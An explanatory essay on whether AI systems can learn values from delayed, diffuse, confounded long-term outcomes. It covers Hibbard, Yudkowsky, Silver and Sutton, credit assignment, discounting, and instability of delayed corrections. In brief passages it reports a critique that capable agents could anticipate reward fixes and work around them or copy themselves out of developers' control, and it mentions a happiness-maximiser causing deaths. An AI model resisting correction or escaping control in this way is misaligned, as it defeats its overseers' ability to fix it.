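# Learning values from long-term effects when consequences are delayed, diffuse and confounded

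## The proposal to let long-term effects teach an AI its values

One proposal for giving an artificial intelligence good values is to have it learn them from the long-term effects of its actions. Developers would let the system act in the world, watch how people fare over the following years, and adjust the system to favour whatever did people good. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error. The proposal is attractive partly because nobody has managed to write down what a good outcome is for every person in every situation. Human judges who rate an AI's answers on the spot may also reward flattery, or bad advice that sounds good. Such answers seem less likely to be rewarded if the system is judged by how people's lives turn out.

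Such a test may not yield a usable *training signal*, the information a learning system uses to adjust itself. Some effects on people's lives are *delayed*, so nobody can observe them until long after the action that caused them. Some are *diffuse*, meaning they are small for each person but spread over many people. Nearly all are mixed with the effects of whatever else happened in the meantime.

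### Hibbard's plan

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out an early version in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He proposed giving intelligent machines emotions, by which he meant the basic values that strengthen some behaviours and weaken others as a mind learns. He argued against trying to control them with laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. Under his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into much more capable machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machines had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

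Even in this first version, Hibbard wanted machines to value future happiness as well as present smiles. They would learn to predict it, as investors' programs predict share prices, and treat the predictions themselves as values, alongside predictions of health and wealth. He also saw some of the problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, since their deaths would raise the average. His model was the love of a mother who values each of her children and attends most to those in greatest need.

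Hibbard revised the plan over the next five years. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he made the target long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, that people who chase pleasure tend not to find happiness. He also proposed that the machine go on counting people after death, at the lowest possible happiness, so that an unhappy person's death would not register as an improvement. By June 2006 he had given up hard-wiring. In a message to the SL4 mailing list that month, he proposed that machines continually relearn how to recognise people and their emotions, because people would change. He still held that collective long-term human happiness should be the basic value, and he conceded that making reinforcement learning work would mean solving several open problems.

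Years before, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard had described one of those problems as the main difficulty for any reinforcement learner: rewards and punishments can come significantly later than the behaviours that caused them, and several behaviours may have come before the result. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. In a December 2002 message, *Re: FAI and SSSM*, he promised something like heaven on earth from superintelligent machines, provided that they learned from human happiness and could solve this problem well enough to think about happiness over the long run. That is a large assumption, but Hibbard thought the solution was to give the machine a simulation of the world.

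### Reward, return and credit

A *reward* is a number scoring what happened at one moment. The *return* is the sum of later rewards, often with distant ones counted less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less each later reward counts. If each step is a year and γ is 0.9, a reward ten years further off counts for about 35 percent as much. A learner that tries to maximize the return will accept a poor reward today for better ones later, provided γ is high enough. In his 2005 paper, Hibbard called for discounting that weights long-term satisfaction heavily, which means a γ close to 1, so that machines would not pander to people's immediate pleasure and leave them unhappy later.

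*Credit assignment* is working out which earlier actions produced a later result, and how much each contributed. A beginner who loses a chess game on move 40 may have made the losing mistake on move 12, and will learn the wrong lesson by blaming move 39. Credit assignment is harder in a person's life, because nobody can replay their thirties with a different choice. In chess, the rules never change, the player can set up the position again and try another twelfth move, and a computer can play thousands of games in an afternoon.

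The learner needs to know each action's *causal effect*, which is the difference between what happened after the action and what would have happened without it. The second outcome never occurs, so nobody can observe it. Suppose an AI advises a woman to change careers, and ten years later she is happier. The advice may have caused this, but she may have been about to change careers anyway, or her happiness may have nothing to do with work.

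Confounders can distort a comparison between people who received the AI's advice and people who didn't. A *confounder* influences both the action taken and the outcome, so the two are correlated for reasons other than the action's effect. Suppose the AI gives career advice mainly to people who ask for it, and most of those people are already miserable at work. Ten years later, the advised group could be less happy than the rest even if the advice helped everyone who received it. A system that learned from the raw comparison would learn not to give advice.

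Hibbard's 2005 paper rightly defines credit assignment as tracing cause and effect between behaviours and future rewards. By that definition, a machine that has only noticed that certain behaviours correlate with human happiness has not solved the problem.

### Yudkowsky's wish for a fixed point outside reinforcement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought reinforcement was entirely the wrong source of values. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly", with a capital F, for AI systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. In his design, Friendliness is the AI's one ultimate goal, and every other goal matters only as far as it serves Friendliness. The AI's current idea of Friendliness is a hypothesis about something outside the AI,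 so it can be wrong, and the programmers' statements are evidence about what Friendliness is.

In his reply to Hibbard's December 2002 message, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how Hibbard's design would recover from a philosophical error by its programmers. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI should aim at roughly what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that those wishes agree.

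*Objectively defined friendliness* here means a target for an AI's values that is specified independently of how the AI's past actions turned out. The target would stay the same even if a bad policy happened to be followed by good years. The AI's moral views could still improve. In a message of May 2003, Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI needs the human capability for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time".

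Hibbard raised a fair objection to this in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He argued that only an AI that was already superintelligent could work out what Yudkowsky's friendliness was, which left the programmers to pick the values that guided its learning until then. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete. By June 2006 he judged it more harshly than Hibbard had, writing in another message to the list that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct. He still wanted such a target after giving up his first design for one.

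### The revival in the "era of experience"

The idea of learning from long-run consequences returned in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), this time from two central figures in the field. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton do not cite Hibbard, and they are mainly concerned with capability. They think AI systems trained on human data will reach the limits of human knowledge, and that the next generation will learn mostly from its own interactions with the world.

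Silver and Sutton object that current practice relies on human prejudgement. An expert rates an AI's proposed cake recipe or treatment plan before anyone has eaten the cake or had the treatment, so the AI can never discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment after the action. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and a system meant to reduce global warming could learn from carbon dioxide measurements. People's own reports also count as grounded if they report a consequence, such as how the cake tasted or whether the headache went away.

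Silver and Sutton also describe agents that live in one continuing stream of experience, as people do, whereas most chatbot training has treated a conversation as a short episode with little effect on the next. The health assistant would follow trends over many months, and the tutor would adapt its methods over months or even years. A single step could bring no immediate benefit, or even do some short-term harm, and still contribute to long-term success. Hibbard had the same ambition, but he also wrote about love and emotions.

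The proposal still leaves open who decides which signals count. Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that is a neural network. It takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on grounded signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user can also say how satisfied they are, and that feedback adjusts the reward function. Learning therefore happens on two levels, with the agent pursuing grounded signals at the lower level and user feedback changing which signals it pursues and how it combines them at the upper level.

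They argue that this has a safety benefit, since misaligned reward functions can often be "incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI that makes paperclips without limit. They say that signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward function before paperclip production consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system or neglecting long-term well-being, and they add that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

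Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AI can learn from physical experience only as fast as events unfold. Even a drug designed with AI needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. They count this as a possible safety benefit, a "natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself. They do not connect this delay to the correction of bad reward functions, which it also slows. Trial and error can quickly correct a reward function that annoys users within a week, but if the harm takes ten years to show, the agent keeps acting on the bad reward function until then.

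Critics have mostly questioned whether developers could still correct a capable agent. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* grants that running an agent, observing its behavior and then fixing the reward works well today. It argues that this method will fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate the fix and work around it, and that for some plans, such as an agent copying itself out of its developers' control, any later update comes too late. That may well be right, but whether the correction itself would be right, even with a fully cooperative agent, is a separate question.

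The paper has had strong backing. Sutton presented its ideas at an event hosted by Amii, a Canadian AI institute, which described the talk as his first large-scale public presentation after receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Amii, 2025). Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. A blog article, *Era of Experience* (2026), put the company's reported first funding round at around one billion dollars.

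### Learning what works and learning what to want

"Learning from outcomes" can mean learning which actions serve an end the AI already has, or learning which ends to have. Both proposals contain some of each. Hibbard recognized this distinction in his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them.

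Suppose a health assistant finds, from years of records, that evening walks improve its user's sleep more than herbal tea does. It has learned a means to better sleep. Now suppose the user would be better off sleeping a little less and seeing her friends more. For the assistant to learn this, what it counts as success has to change, and more sleep data would not obviously change that.

Hibbard's later design tries to cover both. In a message of 5 June 2006, he quoted his 2004 proposal for two interacting sets of learning processes. The first set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The second learns how to behave, reinforced by happiness as the first set recognises it. The second set is therefore learning actions, while the first is revising what "happiness" covers, which is at least part of learning an end.

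Silver and Sutton's two levels divide in a similar way. In a footnote, however, they say one could treat human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, with everything beneath it serving as a means. On that reading, the upper level does not learn its end from outcomes either, because user feedback is the end, as human happiness was for Hibbard, who held that values can derive only from other values. In each design, the designers supply the *standard of evaluation*, meaning whatever determines that one observed outcome is better than another.

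### A worked example

To keep these questions apart, imagine an AI assistant with 100 million users. Its developers could make it contradict users more often when it thinks they are wrong. This would change each user's life satisfaction ten years later by 0.01 standard deviations, but nobody knows in which direction.

A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points, the change moves each user by 0.02 points, which is too little for any of them to notice. Across 100 million users, though, the total equals moving a million people by 2 points each, assuming small changes can be added up this way.

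Contradicting users could plausibly help or harm them. They may drop a bad investment or see a doctor sooner, but they may also feel belittled and stop asking, or follow the assistant when it is wrong. Ratings collected at the end of each conversation would not settle whether contradiction helps, because people can dislike a correction that serves them well. This makes the question a fair test of the proposal, since Hibbard, or Silver and Sutton, would want long-term consequences to overrule immediate reactions in such cases.

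In the terms above, the action is the switch to contradicting users more often, and the reward is each user's life satisfaction ten years later. The causal effect is the difference of 0.01 standard deviations between that score and the score the same user would have reported without the switch. Confounders are easy to find. For example, a user going through a bad year may say more things that the assistant takes for mistakes, which leads it to contradict them more often. That user may also be less satisfied a decade later for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

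The example makes the proposal's task easier in two ways. It assumes that life satisfaction is the right thing to care about, so the assistant has to learn only which action to take, not what to aim for. It also fixes the size of the effect in advance, leaving only its sign to be learned, whereas a real developer would know neither.

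## How delay weakens the signal

Suppose the assistant contradicts a user today, and this changes how satisfied she is with her life ten years from now. The assistant can learn from this only if the satisfaction rating she gives then changes how it behaves in similar conversations. Reinforcement learning has standard methods for crediting a late result to an early action. They work well in games and simulations, but longer delays make the signal fainter, noisier or slower to arrive.

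In most of these methods, the learner estimates the return that will follow each action available in each situation. Researchers call this estimate the action's *value*, and the learner mostly picks actions with high values. When a reward arrives, the learner discounts it for the delay and compares the result with the value it had given the earlier action. It then moves that value part of the way towards the result, which makes the action more or less likely in similar situations. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that values are useful because they condense what is likely to happen later into a number the learner can use now.

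### Discounting and the effective horizon

A late reward may count for too little. The weights in the return add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps ahead the learner looks. A reward that many steps away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and the weight shrinks quickly for later rewards.

Even with γ = 0.99 and steps of one day, the effective horizon is only 100 days. An effect ten years away, or about 3,650 steps, is multiplied by 0.99³⁶⁵⁰, which is about 10⁻¹⁶. It would have to be ten quadrillion times as large as an immediate effect to count equally. Neural networks usually store numbers to about seven significant digits or fewer, so adding a discounted effect this small to a reward of ordinary size would not change the stored sum.

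An effect ten years away keeps half its weight only if γ³⁶⁵⁰ equals 0.5, which requires a daily γ of about 0.9998 and gives an effective horizon of more than fourteen years. (The discount of 0.9 per year in the previous section is about 0.9997 per day.) So a learner that ignores the next decade at a γ of 0.99 gives it real weight at 0.9998. Outcome data can't settle which value is right, because γ is part of the goal the designers set for the learner.

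Setting γ very close to 1 makes the return noisier. Suppose a health assistant of the kind Silver and Sutton describe receives a reward every day, and each reward carries independent random noise of the same size. With γ = 0.99, the noise in the whole return is about 7 times the noise of a single day. With γ = 0.9998 it is about 50 times, because thousands of days now count. The effect of one piece of advice in the first week is little or no bigger than before, so the learner needs roughly fifty times as much data to detect it as it did with γ = 0.99.

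### Waiting for the whole return

The simplest way to learn an action's value is to take the action many times, let events run to the end each time, add up the discounted rewards, and average the totals. Researchers call this *Monte Carlo* learning. The average is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, however long the delay, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of totals in it.

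Each return contains a lot of noise. Between the advice and the report ten years later, the user may marry, lose a job or fall ill, and all of that affects the number credited to the advice. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) isolates this problem in a test where the learner chooses the left or right half of a branching tree and then moves at random to the bottom. Each fork adds an amount to the total, which the learner receives only at the end. The learner controls only the first choice, but the luck of the later forks can hide which half was better.

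A theorem in the same paper describes how far this noise spreads. One random event late in a run adds variance to the estimate for every earlier situation that can lead to it. As the delay gets longer, the number of such situations at first grows exponentially, because each has several predecessors, and those have predecessors of their own. Once nearly every earlier situation can lead to the event, the number grows only in proportion to the delay. The paper's introduction mentions only the exponential growth, which makes long delays sound worse than the theorem implies.

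### Passing estimates back one step at a time

The alternative is to learn from the next step without waiting for the end. In *temporal difference* learning, the learner updates a value as soon as it sees what happens next:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next step − old value)

The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each update moves. In effect, the learner uses its own estimate for next year as a stand-in for all the years after it. This removes most of the noise, since one year involves less luck than ten. The learner can also start at once, whereas methods without such stand-ins need complete runs, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out. But whenever the estimate for next year is wrong, the error biases this year's value.

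The correction travels back slowly. Suppose the ten years are divided into ten yearly steps, with a single reward of 1 at the end, no discounting, α = 0.1 and all values starting at zero. The first user's record changes only the last step's value, which rises to 0.1. The second user's record is the first to change the ninth step's value, which rises to 0.01. The first step's value doesn't change until the tenth user's record, which raises it by one ten-billionth.

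Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved the general version. An action i steps before the end gets no update before roughly the ith run, and that first update multiplies the reward by α for every step it has travelled. They concluded that temporal difference learning needs a number of updates exponential in the delay. That seems too strong for a case this simple. The first update is tiny, but later ones build on each other, and the first step's value gets halfway to its true value after about a hundred users. With α fixed, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the number of users needed. They were considering learners that take random paths and rarely repeat one, which is closer to real life, and in their experiments on small artificial tasks, learning time did grow very steeply with delay.

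One older fix is to keep a record of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*, so that a reward can update all of them at once. Each action's weight in the record shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting (γ = 1), an action ten steps back gets 35 percent of the update that the latest action gets, but one 120 steps back gets about three millionths. Setting λ to 1 stops this fading but makes the updates as noisy as in Monte Carlo learning.

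How much a delay weakens the signal depends on the number of steps, so a developer could shorten the chain by making each step a year rather than a day. This helps, but it also combines a year of conversations into one step, so the learner can't tell which of several hundred replies did the user good.

### RUDDER's remedy and later work

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER to remove the delay by moving the reward earlier. It trains a neural network to predict the final return from the record of a run, updating the prediction at every step. If the prediction jumps when the learner picks up a key, the learner immediately receives a reward equal to the jump. As long as these rewards add up to the original return, the best *policy* (the learner's rule for choosing actions) stays the same. Ideally, learning a value then only requires averaging immediate rewards.

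In one test of RUDDER, a method for learning from delayed rewards, the learner has to walk to a bomb and defuse it. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward. The large reward for defusing the bomb comes only at the end, and only half the time. An assistant that can please a user now or help her later faces a similar choice. RUDDER solved the task faster than Monte Carlo learning, temporal difference learning and tree search at every delay tested. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari video games, where adding it to a standard method sped up learning on 32 and improved final scores on 29. The gains were clearest in games where rewards came late.

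RUDDER needs fewer runs, but its network can learn only from completed runs. For the assistant, the first training example would not be ready for ten years. The RUDDER paper also warns that the network struggles with very long sequences and that redistributing rewards can create spurious rewards. A jump in the network's prediction reflects information it used to predict the result, which may not be what caused the result.

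Later researchers tried other ways of sharing out a late reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several, including one that gives every step an equal share. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested whether better memory would solve the problem. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, in a maze with a long corridor and a fork at the far end. In the first version, the learner starts beside a sign showing which way to turn and only has to remember it. Transformers succeeded at 1,500 steps. In the second version, the sign is one step behind the start, so the right first move is away from the goal, and its benefit appears only at the end. Transformers failed at 250 steps. These networks were small by today's standards, but the experiment separates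 remembering an early event from working out that an early action mattered.

The problem has since become central to training AI agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it published between January 2024 and July 2026. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take from ten to more than a hundred turns before it receives a single signal of success or failure. Common training methods spread that signal evenly across the turns, so when a run fails, one bad move on turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of good moves after it. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter runs.

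Many of the newer methods estimate an action's effect better by returning to an earlier point in the task. If developers can restore the exact situation before turn 3 and let the agent try something else, comparing the two outcomes over many attempts gives a fair estimate of what the move contributed. Zhang proves this, and also proves that without such resets a record of text, actions and results may not be enough, because the same record can fit a world where the action helps and a world where it does equal harm. It is also unknown whether the assistant helps or harms a user by contradicting them, and developers can't reset a user's life as they can a software task.

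Researchers still study the general problem on simulated robots, which are also easy to reset. In *SpikeCredit*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe rewards that come only at the end as a fundamental challenge, because many different accounts of which step mattered fit the same final score. Their method raised scores several-fold on four simulated bodies learning to move, and on one of them, a swimmer, it beat a learner that received rewards throughout.

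Another response is to avoid long runs. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the need for long-run data rules out some uses of reinforcement learning, such as in health care. It proposes training on nearby goals to get a policy that also reaches distant ones. This makes sense if a distant goal is a series of nearby ones, as it is for a robot crossing a room. It is much less clear whether a good life is a series of good months, which is what learning from long-term effects was supposed to show.

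### Counting the rounds

The methods so far are described in terms of runs or updates, but a developer also has to consider how many years they take. If an effect takes ten years to appear, a developer who starts today can use the results to revise the assistant once every ten years, which allows four successive revisions in forty years.

This is less bleak than it sounds, because each round can be very wide. With 100 million users, a developer could try a thousand versions of the assistant at once, with 100,000 people on each, and compare them all in year 10. New trials could also start every year, so that after the first decade some result would always be coming in. What parallel trials cannot shorten is a chain of lessons in which each depends on the one before. If the results of year 10 suggest a version nobody had thought of, its own results arrive in year 20. A trial that starts in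 year 9 gets no help from any ten-year result. (Corrections this late can also overshoot, which is a separate problem.)

The theory of *online learning*, in which a learner makes one decision after another and gets feedback as it goes, offers a way to quantify the effect of delay. The usual measure is *regret*, which is how much less reward the learner earned than it would have earned by choosing the single best option every time. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that how much delay increases regret depends on the kind of environment the learner is in.

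In the easier case, called stochastic, every option has a fixed spread of possible results, and each result is an independent draw from it. Delay then only adds to regret, and for each inferior option it adds at most the number of results outstanding at any one time, multiplied by how much worse the option is. Suppose the assistant's developers choose once a year between contradicting users more and contradicting them less, and each result takes ten years to arrive. The delay adds at most about ten years of the worse choice, which is tolerable over a century but takes up a quarter of a forty-year period.

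In the harsher case, which Joulani and colleagues call adversarial, the results can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has picked to mislead the learner. Their method handles delay here by running several copies of an ordinary learner. While one copy waits for feedback, another makes the next decision. With yearly decisions and a ten-year wait, this takes eleven copies, each of which makes only three or four decisions in forty years. For a typical learner, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, regret ends up about 3.3 times as large as without the delay.

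The earlier paper leaves open whether this multiplication is unavoidable when the learner, like the assistant, sees results only for the options it chose. According to the later *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), delay adds to the losses of the best possible methods, rather than multiplying them, in both the adversarial and stochastic cases. The added amount keeps growing with the number of decisions in the adversarial case, but depends only on how many results are missing in the stochastic case.

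A society fits neither description well. It isn't trying to fool the assistant, but its results aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution either, because people change, partly in response to the assistant. The adversarial results allow for change, but they compare the learner with the best single option over the whole period. If the right amount of contradiction in 2030 is wrong in 2060, matching that option doesn't mean the learner did well. The comparison also assumes that a different choice in the first decade would not have changed the circumstances of later decades, which is hard to believe for an assistant with 100 million users.

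### Long horizons without many more samples

The most encouraging theoretical results for the proposal come from *horizon-free* reinforcement learning. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of *episodes*, or complete runs, needed to learn a task grows in proportion to the number of steps in each, even after rewards are put on the same scale. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* They gave a method for which the number of episodes required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, raised to some fixed power, so going from 10 steps to 3,650 makes fairly little difference. That method was far too slow to run in practice. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) gave one that runs in reasonable time and, given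 enough episodes, needs barely more of them than a learner whose tasks are all one step long.

Wang and colleagues' method reuses experience. Once the learner has recorded what tends to follow a given action in a given situation, it can use that record to evaluate any policy that takes the same action there. It joins pieces from different runs into a run that never happened, which lets it score policies it has never tried. Demographers calculate life expectancy in a similar way. They chain this year's death rates at every age into one imaginary life, so they don't have to follow this year's newborns for a lifetime.

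If developers could do this with the assistant, they might not have to wait ten years, because they could observe users at every stage for one year and combine the observations. This is a serious reply to the argument from delay, but how far it succeeds depends on the theorems' assumptions.

They assume that the total reward in an episode has a fixed maximum. This assumption holds here because a life satisfaction score has a minimum and a maximum.

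They also assume a limited list of situations, or *states*, and the number of episodes needed grows with the length of the list. Suppose the developers describe each user with ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 states, and want to decide for each state whether to contradict more. The effect in the worked example is 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, or 0.002 of the range. The main term in the bound of Zhang and colleagues is the number of states times the number of actions, divided by the square of the accuracy, here 0.002. That comes to about 500 million episodes before constants and logarithms, which is five times the number of users the assistant has. Choosing one setting for everybody would take far fewer episodes.

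Ten facts would also be too few, because the stitching is valid only if two people in the same state have the same prospects, whatever their past. Suppose two users have the same job, income and health, but one has spent five years being contradicted and has become either more careful or more timid. If the list of facts leaves this out, the learner treats the two users as interchangeable, and the stitched estimate misses the effect it is meant to measure.

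The assumption that episodes can be repeated holds for some effects but not others. The theorems assume the learner can restart as often as it needs, and they count episodes regardless of how long each takes. A thousand ten-year episodes in a row would take ten thousand years. Individual users are close to separate episodes running in parallel, which may be good enough for effects that stay within one person's life. This fails for effects on things people share, such as their willingness to argue with one another or to trust doctors, because the whole society is then a single episode that nobody can restart.

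The assumption of a fixed environment fails most clearly. Zhang and colleagues note that if the rules differ from step to step within an episode, regret must grow by the square root of the number of steps, a factor of about 60 for ten years of daily steps. Rules that vary by step could account for life working differently at forty than at thirty, provided it changes in the same way for everyone, but not for historical change, because people who turn forty in 2036 live in a different world from people who turned forty in 2026. Life expectancy figures have the same weakness, since they are right about today's babies only if death rates don't change.

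The assistant changes too. An action's value depends on the policy that follows it, so the effect of contradicting a user this year depends on what later versions of the assistant say to her over the next nine. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a mild form of this problem in ordinary training, where the values the learner is trying to estimate keep changing as the policy improves. Over ten years, the changes are much larger. A ten-year result that arrived in December 2026 would be about advice given in December 2016, before today's kind of language model existed.

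## Why late corrections may fail to settle

Suppose the developers accept the wait and revise the assistant every year, using results that are ten years old. The assistant may then swing from one mistake to the opposite one instead of improving slowly but steadily, and the swings can grow.

A simplified example shows why. An assistant has a single setting, which is how many statements it contradicts out of every 100 it thinks are mistaken. The setting has been 40 for the past decade. The best setting is 30, but nobody knows this. We generously assume that each ten-year result shows exactly how far off the setting was ten years earlier. Each year, the developers correct the current setting by only a fifth of that old error.

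| Year | Setting in use | Setting that the newest result describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 14 | 30 |
| 25 | 31 | 14 |
| 35 | 54 | 31 |

The assistant reaches the best setting, 30, in year 5, but the results still reflect the old setting of 40, so the developers keep cutting. By the time a result shows that 30 was right, the setting is down to 14. In year 35 it is 24 points too high, more than twice the original error of 10.

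### How large a correction can be

Let x(n) be the error in round n, k the delay in rounds, and q the fraction of the old error that each correction removes. Then

x(n+1) = x(n) − q·x(n−k)

With no delay, each round multiplies the error by 1 − q. The error shrinks for any q between 0 and 2, although above 1 it changes sign every round. With a delay, the error dies away only if

0 < q < 2cos(kπ/(2k+1))

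Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and proves a more general version. The proof substitutes errors of the form x(n) = zⁿ into the equation, which gives zᵏ⁺¹ − zᵏ + q = 0. Solutions for z can be complex, which represents a swing in the error, and the error dies away only if every solution has a size below 1. As q rises, the first solutions reach size 1 exactly at the limit above, where they represent a swing that repeats every 4k + 2 rounds without growing or fading. With yearly rounds and a ten-year delay, one full swing at the limit takes 42 years.

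*New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) also gives a stricter limit, below which the error can shrink without swinging. For a delay of k rounds, where k is at least 1, this limit is kᵏ/(k+1)ᵏ⁺¹.

| Delay in rounds (k) | Largest q before swings stop fading | Largest q without swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
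| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.018 |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe correction, so learning takes about twice as long. If the developers in the example correct 3.5 percent of the old error each year, they avoid overshooting but need 38 years to remove 90 percent of the original error. At 5 percent, they need only 21 years and overshoot by about 6 percent of the original error. A little overshooting is therefore worth accepting. With no delay, they could remove the whole error in one round.

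### Stale gradients

The same equation arises when engineers train a neural network on many machines at once. Each machine uses its own copy of the network to compute a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. By the time the gradient arrives, other machines have already changed the parameters, so it is stale.

Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, showed that near a solution the average error follows the equation above, where q is the learning rate times the solution's sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards around it. They then trained an image classifier without delay until it reached a steady state, introduced delays, and checked whether training left that solution. As predicted, the largest learning rate at which training stayed there fell in inverse proportion to the delay.

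The same pattern also appears in reinforcement learning for language models. To save time, developers often let slightly outdated copies of a model write the answers that the newest copy learns from. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, refreshed these copies every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates at each interval. On two small Llama models trained on mathematics problems, the largest stable learning rate again fell roughly in inverse proportion to the interval.

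Above that rate, training collapsed with a sudden, severe drop in reward, rather than swinging gently around the right answer. Lowering the rate without bringing it below the threshold only delayed the collapse. Halving it doubled the number of updates before the drop. Some of these runs improved at first and then lost their gains, so rising scores didn't show that training was stable. The mechanism is more complicated than the simple equation because stale answers also bias the direction of each update. Still, developers could likewise see the assistant improve for its first five years even though its training was unstable.

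Limiting the delay helps. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model learned more slowly at first when its training allowed older answers. Another remedy is to weight each old answer by how likely the current model is to produce it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that stale answers can receive huge weights, which make the updates noisy, and that capping the weights introduces bias. The paper's method limits that bias and outperformed the alternatives tested on several reasoning benchmarks.

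These delays are measured in updates, though, and the mathematics problems stay the same. Over ten years, the assistant may change so much that few old conversations resemble anything it would now say. Reweighting also can't correct for changes in the users.

### Corrections already on the way

The developers in the example of the overshooting assistant could avoid overshooting, because they know what they have changed. If a result shows that the setting was 10 points too high ten years ago, and they have cut it by 10 points since, they can work out that no further cut is needed. A learner that keeps track of its changes in this way can make large corrections despite the delay. The equation describes a learner that corrects the current system for each old error as if nothing had changed in between.

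People are bad at this kind of accounting, even in a fairly simple game. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper for an article published in 1989, analysed the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT had long used to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders from stock and order more from the next player up the chain. Orders and shipments take time, so beer arrives at least three or four weeks after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar.

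Customers buy four cases a week at first. In week 5 demand rises to eight and stays there for the rest of the game, which lasts about 36 weeks. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players may not discuss their plans, but they can see one another's stocks on the board.

Sterman had records of 48 games and kept the 11 that were free of serious bookkeeping errors. Their 44 players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. On average, teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that he tuned by computer simulation and restricted to the information players had. Orders and stocks swung in cycles of about 21 weeks. Weekly customer demand had risen by four cases, but the factory's weekly orders rose by an average of 28 at their peak. The average across all the games may have been worse, since the most extreme games were slightly more likely to contain bookkeeping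 errors and be excluded.

The main cause was players giving too little weight to beer they had already ordered. Sterman compared this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come. When he fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions, the average player took account of only 34 percent of the beer on its way. Under the best version of the rule, a player would count all of it and order enough each week to make up the whole remaining shortfall. Delay alone therefore didn't force the players to learn slowly, and a computer could easily avoid this particular mistake.

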